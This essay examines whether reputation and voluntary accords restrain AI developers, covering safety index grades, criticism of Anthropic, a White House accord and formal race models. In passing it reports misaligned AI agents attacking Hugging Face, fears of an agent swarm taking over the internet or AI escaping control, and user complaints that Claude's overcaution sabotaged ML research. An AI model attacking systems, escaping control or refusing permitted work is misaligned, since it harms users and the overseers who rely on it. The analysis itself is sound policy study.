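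### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies school-style grades. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models described earlier. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

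| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
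| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

There is little sign that bad grades make companies more careful. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their poor results in the December 2025 edition. By July, Meta had improved slightly, but the other two had fallen to an F. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework but does not link it to the earlier grade. New laws may better explain the framework, since the institute notes that five companies published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

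A company loses marks if it doesn't answer the survey, because taking part is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy and still be careful, so this indicator partly measures agreement with a political position.

Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of that penalty may be fair, because users can retrain these models to remove their safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

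eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that it struggles to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Openness alone can make a noticeable difference to the result. A company that rose from D to B+ in information sharing and changed nothing else would add about 0.38 to its overall score, enough to lift a 2.0 from C to C+.

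### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

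*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges from the centre. The centre said that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic itself announced the February change, so the dispute on that point is whether the change was justified.

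The Center for AI Safety called the signatories "a rare coalition" in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). There were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

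People with such different aims would struggle to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement contains no request for a specific change. The Index gave the company clearer advice, including that it restore its commitments to pause.

The two judgements of Anthropic also came partly from the same people. Tegmark's institute had ranked the company first of nine four months earlier, and David Krueger, one of the seven graders, signed the statement too. The two views are compatible, because a C+ can be the best grade when companies score poorly overall. A company can therefore come top of a safety ranking and still face a public campaign calling it unsafe. The organisers said they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company.

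An Anthropic spokesperson, asked about the company's break with safety advocates, said it had tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). This reply addresses the general accusation but not the three charges. In September, Anthropic had defended its record by pointing to its responsible scaling policy (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*), which critics say it weakened.

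Investors still bought shares after the statement. The share sale the next day raised a record of more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and fell closer to $1 trillion over the following week or so, but no evidence links that fall to the statement.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and was not reacting to a particular incident, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Criticism may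 have contributed, but the training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared.

### Do staff, customers and investors act on safety records?

The best evidence concerns staff. Nolan reports that seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. OpenAI therefore lost staff because of its reputation, but those people built another frontier developer. The critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* argues that a safety-first image helped Anthropic attract recruits and investors, and that the company then sped up the race.

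Staff can also damage a company's reputation by leaving. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. His resignation made headlines around the world and prompted the company to defend itself publicly. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so it can replace people who leave over safety more easily than it could in 2021.

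The evidence on customers is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic's positions had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners, while businesses kept paying premium prices for its models. Those businesses may have been paying for quality rather than safety.

Caution can also drive customers away. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) quotes a user who was so frustrated with Claude's behaviour in machine-learning research that he now sends the work to rival models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't degrade answers when people use the model, but that it had limited some AI research skills during training. One user's complaint is weak evidence about the whole market. Still, customers notice at once when precautions make a model less useful, but never see the accidents those precautions prevent.

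Investors gave a more encouraging signal when Anthropic announced its delay. Its shares rose, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is a counterexample to Martin's argument that the likely market reaction discourages executives from slowing down. But it is a single case, other news can move a share price on the same day, and a six-week delay costs far less than a long slowdown. The Department of War sent the opposite signal when it moved most of its AI work away from Anthropic.

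### When reputation rewards the wrong things

A company can improve its image without becoming safer. One of the Index's graders warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives although they barely differ on the largest risks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

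Criticism seems more likely to work when the change is easy to make and outsiders can check it. According to the critical post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic dropped its non-disparagement clauses, which stop former staff from criticising a company, after a public outcry over OpenAI's. Dropping them matters because former employees are one of the few sources of information that a company doesn't control. Meta still actively enforces such an agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute.

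Public criticism can also punish companies for being open. Suppose two developers each have ten serious safety failures in a year. One looks hard, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds and publishes two. Customers who count published failures will choose the second. Scorecards partly correct this by giving marks for disclosure, but campaigns and headlines usually don't. The first accusation in the November statement depends on Anthropic's own warnings about self-improving AI, and a rival might conclude that giving no warnings is safer. But if nobody challenged companies' safety claims, careless companies could make the same claims as careful ones and earn the same praise.

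Concern for reputation influences companies least when safety measures would hurt their business. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some of them cited competition. One of the graders wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four companies still took the top four places in the Index.

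## Whether rivals keep a safety promise without enforcement

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

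| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure the company acts on them |

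The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. In passages that Gan quotes, they say they are "committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now, the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

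The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a series of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The companies also don't have to publish what their auditors find, so a rival can't easily tell whether the others are keeping the promise.

Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Promising to continue an existing practice takes little effort, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety became expensive. Existing controls had also failed to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

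The accord is public, unlike an earlier voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting with leading AI companies in August. The government kept that framework private, which annoyed smaller developers, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

### The call to slow down

Amodei published his essay on pacing 17 days before he signed the accord, which he described to reporters as only "a start". In the essay, he argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

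He wants frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The accord covers safety standards and the outside evaluators he had already promised to bring into Anthropic, but not limits on the rate of progress.

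Other AI leaders joined the call within two days, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. The employees' open letter from July, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. It does not commit any company to slow down.

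Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had just made two consecutive quarterly profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. These criticisms don't show that pacing is unnecessary, because a company can sincerely worry about a risk and also profit from the remedy, but they do give rivals a reason to ask who would lose most under a particular limit.

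### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh studied when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. At any time, each firm can choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

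A disaster can occur at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or increases as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.

A firm races when it develops at full speed, which is set to 1. Two firms that are level with the threshold can instead pace, which means developing at speed g and taking no risk. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own progress and falls by β for each unit of its rival's, so each firm's profit grows by α − β a year if both race and by g(α − β) a year if both pace.

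An income of 1 a year that grows at rate G is worth 1/(r − G) to an owner who discounts the future at rate r. A constant hazard λ of losing everything acts like extra discounting, so the value becomes 1/(r − G + λ). For two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, this gives:

Value of joint racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Value of joint pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which requires

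λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If α − β is 0.10 a year and g is 0.6, profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race and 6 percent when both pace. Pacing gives up 4 percentage points of growth, so it pays if racing carries a hazard of at least 4 percent a year. With a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 11.1 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times current annual profit if the hazard is 2 percent a year, and 7.7 times if it is 8 percent.

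When the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, and leave the rest of the condition unchanged. The condition is harder to meet in a fast-growing industry. If joint racing would raise profits by 50 percent a year, the firms prefer to pace only if the effective hazard is at least 20 percent a year.

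### When each firm chooses alone

The 4 percent figure comes from comparing two joint outcomes. But each firm makes its own choice, so Fudenberg and Koh also calculated two cutoffs that determine when racing and pacing are equilibria. The example below adds α = 0.30 and β = 0.20 to the earlier numbers.

| Effective hazard | What can last | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms level with the threshold will not pace forever | Below 4% a year |
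| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing | 4% to 12% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 12% a year |

The lower cutoff has the same formula as the payoff comparison because a firm that races from a tie can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. If that value exceeds the value of pacing, neither firm will keep a promise to pace. At the upper cutoff, restraint becomes worthwhile even against a rival that always races. A leader that stays at the threshold loses (1 − g)α of its own growth but avoids the danger while it is there.

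Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like the Stag Hunt from the start. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with different parameters, a firm gets 0.400 times its initial annual profit if both firms pace and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither gains by slowing down unless it expects the other to slow down in response.

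Below the lower cutoff, the firms have no such dilemma because racing suits them both. People outside the firms may still be in serious danger. A hazard of 3 percent a year is too low to stop the firms in the example from racing, but over ten years it adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

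Mutual restraint also depends on where the firms start. When one is ahead, the pacing strategy lets the follower race until it catches up, while the leader decides when to wait. If the leader is too far above the safety threshold, it never waits, because it would lose too much growth during a long pause and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout. Firms that delay pacing for too long may therefore never begin.

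In this model, a leader that voluntarily slows down gives up its lead, while a government rule that slowed every company equally would preserve it. The critics' objection that slowing down protects established companies therefore applies much better to such a rule than to voluntary pacing.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth. In the example, raising g from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the bar from 4 to 2 percent a year if the hazard above the threshold is constant. Greater patience can also help, because it makes firms care more about dangers that build up later in the race. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as capability.

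### Retaliation and hidden capabilities

In the middle range, the firms can enforce a promise themselves by threatening to race forever if either one breaks it. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Retaliation failed in the model by Han and colleagues, where an early lead won the whole prize. In this model, the competition has no end point, and a firm that breaks the agreement still faces the danger afterwards.

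But cooperation between firms does not necessarily make them safe. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the discount rate plus the hazard is below α, firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example meets this condition, with a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent. Two companies that trust each other might therefore cooperate to share the profits of a dangerous technology.

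Secrecy weakens retaliation. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms whose progress becomes visible only after a lag of L years. During that time, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 0.6 and a lag of six months, the lead is 0.2 years of full-speed work, or about ten weeks. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap if both firms move at the same speed.

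How much secrecy matters depends on the hazard. Their formula gives these limits for the example, with a discount rate of 15 percent and a constant hazard above the threshold:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Pacing can't hold at any lag |
| 4.5% a year | About 8 months |
| 5% a year | About 17 months |
| 8% a year | About 6.5 years |
| 12% a year or more | Pacing can hold at any lag |

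Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, an 8-month lag would shrink to less than four weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress. To do so, the evaluators would have to tell rivals something useful in time, which the terms described earlier don't always allow. Information helps here because the rivals have an agreement to protect. There are no agreements in the earlier models where learning a rival's position could raise the risk.

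### Why three labs race in Gan's model

Gan reaches a less hopeful conclusion. His model follows three labs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research throughout this period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

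Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Gan calls the resulting cut in cumulative hazard the value of a month, V. When the total chance of catastrophe is small, a cut of 0.01 lowers it by roughly one percentage point. The hurdle is the smallest cut for which a lab would accept another month of delay.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
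| r | Cost of waiting a month for the payoff | 0.25% |
| κ | How much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value | 0.5 |

At this value of κ, a lab that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

Suppose one lab considers arriving a month earlier. It gains r by being paid sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from its better odds. If all N labs arrived a month earlier, the total hazard would rise by V, but one lab causes only V/N of that increase. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

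V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, that is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the labs move together. Their odds of winning don't change, and each month of delay removes the full V, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent. Racing labs demand 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as they would if they chose one speed for everyone.

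| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose alone, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The unrestricted common rule nearly halts capability research, while Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. The 12-month version is closer to his "extra year or two". It leaves almost an even chance of catastrophe but still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

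The hurdle also rises with the number of labs, from 5 percent a month for two labs to 10.6 percent for four. Gan finds that two labs would use 11 percent of their compute for research, while four would use 95 percent, which is all the compute not reserved for safety.

### If only one company slows down

A single careful lab can't achieve much in this model, because its rivals keep most of their speed:

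| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little from their original 50 percent, which is some encouragement for a company that acts alone. But for small changes, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. With Gan's inputs, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

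Anthropic's decision to put off its next training run until January is the closest real example of one-sided restraint. The delay is far smaller than any case in the table, and nobody yet knows how rivals will respond.

Without enforcement, the three labs wouldn't keep a promise to slow down either, because each would gain by speeding up again. At the common rule's speed, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent that a lab acting alone would demand.

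### What the accord's audits could achieve

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model, because each company still gains as much from speed as before. Audits could reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. But as described earlier, companies that have to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute also race faster, so the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. By the model's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept research at 50 percent, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

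The accord could slow companies in a way the model leaves out. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board insists on fixing it before training continues, the company loses time. How often this happens depends on what auditors can see and whether boards listen to them. Gan acknowledges that the model can't measure how well audits and board oversight work.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that the race would also stop without a common rule if each lab published all its capability findings immediately. The labs would then share one frontier, so no lab could get ahead and speed would no longer affect who won the prize. They would therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

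Publishing also makes each lab face the full danger of its own research. If only one of three labs does more research, it brings the shared arrival date forward and raises the hazard, each by a third as much as if all three had done more. Because both effects shrink in the same proportion, the lab faces the same trade-off as under a common rule, and stops when V = r.

Real publication would fall well short of this ideal. A lab that released its findings after six months would keep a six-month head start, and a lab that held back its best ideas would again have a private reason to race. The model also ignores the fact that foreign rivals could read the findings. It leaves out criminals who might use them, because the only danger it represents is AI that escapes control.

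Fudenberg and Koh's model requires a much narrower kind of openness. Rivals need to know how capable a company's internal AI systems are, which an evaluator could report without explaining how to build them.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The three companies, the 18-month period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, then sets κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this hard, but can't show that they do.

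Gan also tried a full-speed risk of 25 percent:

| | 75% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Racing hurdle compared with the common rule's | 33 times | 6.9 times |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction in risk from a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Average share of that reduction due to ending the contest | 65% | 44% |

The rest of the reduction comes from making each lab take the whole industry's hazard into account. A common rule still helps considerably in the lower-risk case, but competition for the prize causes less of the problem there.

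No value of κ makes labs settle on a 50 percent research share if the risk is below about 12 percent. They would choose a larger share even without a contest, because the danger would be too small to deter them. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for this model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. The 50 percent assumption also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

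### Why the two models disagree about restraint

Gan's 75 percent risk over 18 months averages out at a hazard of about 92 percent a year. As a rough comparison, a constant hazard that high would rule out permanent racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model at g = 0.6, unless a year of full-speed progress multiplied a firm's own profit about tenfold. Gan's labs race anyway, for several reasons:

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
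|---|---|---|
| Can firms respond to each other? | Yes, at any time | No, each chooses one research share for the whole period |
| What do they compete for? | Continuing profits | Mainly a single prize |
| What can slowing down achieve? | A leader can avoid all risk while it stays at the threshold | One lab can reduce only the hazard from its own research |
| Where does the amount of racing come from? | The model works it out from the risk and profits | Gan assumes it and fits the contest to match |

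A lab's ability to respond to its rivals matters most when promises are unenforced. In Gan's model, a lab can't punish a rival for speeding up, so nothing deters the rival from breaking its promise. Gan acknowledges that the result could change if labs could see who was ahead and adjust their strategies. He also warns that a secret advance would improve a cheater's odds even if everyone else complied. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar about hidden capabilities.

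Real companies can respond to each other, so Gan's model probably understates the scope for mutual restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and both know how dangerous the technology is and where the safety threshold lies. Frontier developers have no agreed threshold. If one company in the earlier example thinks the hazard is 10 percent a year and its rival thinks it is 2 percent, the rival will see no reason to pace, and the first company's threat to race will not deter it.

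### From promises to a speed limit

Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Such a law could provide the common rule that the accord lacks.

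Amodei still believes that a company can influence its rivals by example, without a law. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and it is most plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. A company that copies a slowdown, by contrast, risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei concedes that setting an example works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

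Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He also notes that OpenAI wants to pace AI development. Support from both OpenAI and Anthropic could make it easier to pass an American law limiting the speed of development, but the law would not bind developers in China. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, each country would need to see the other's internal progress soon enough to respond.
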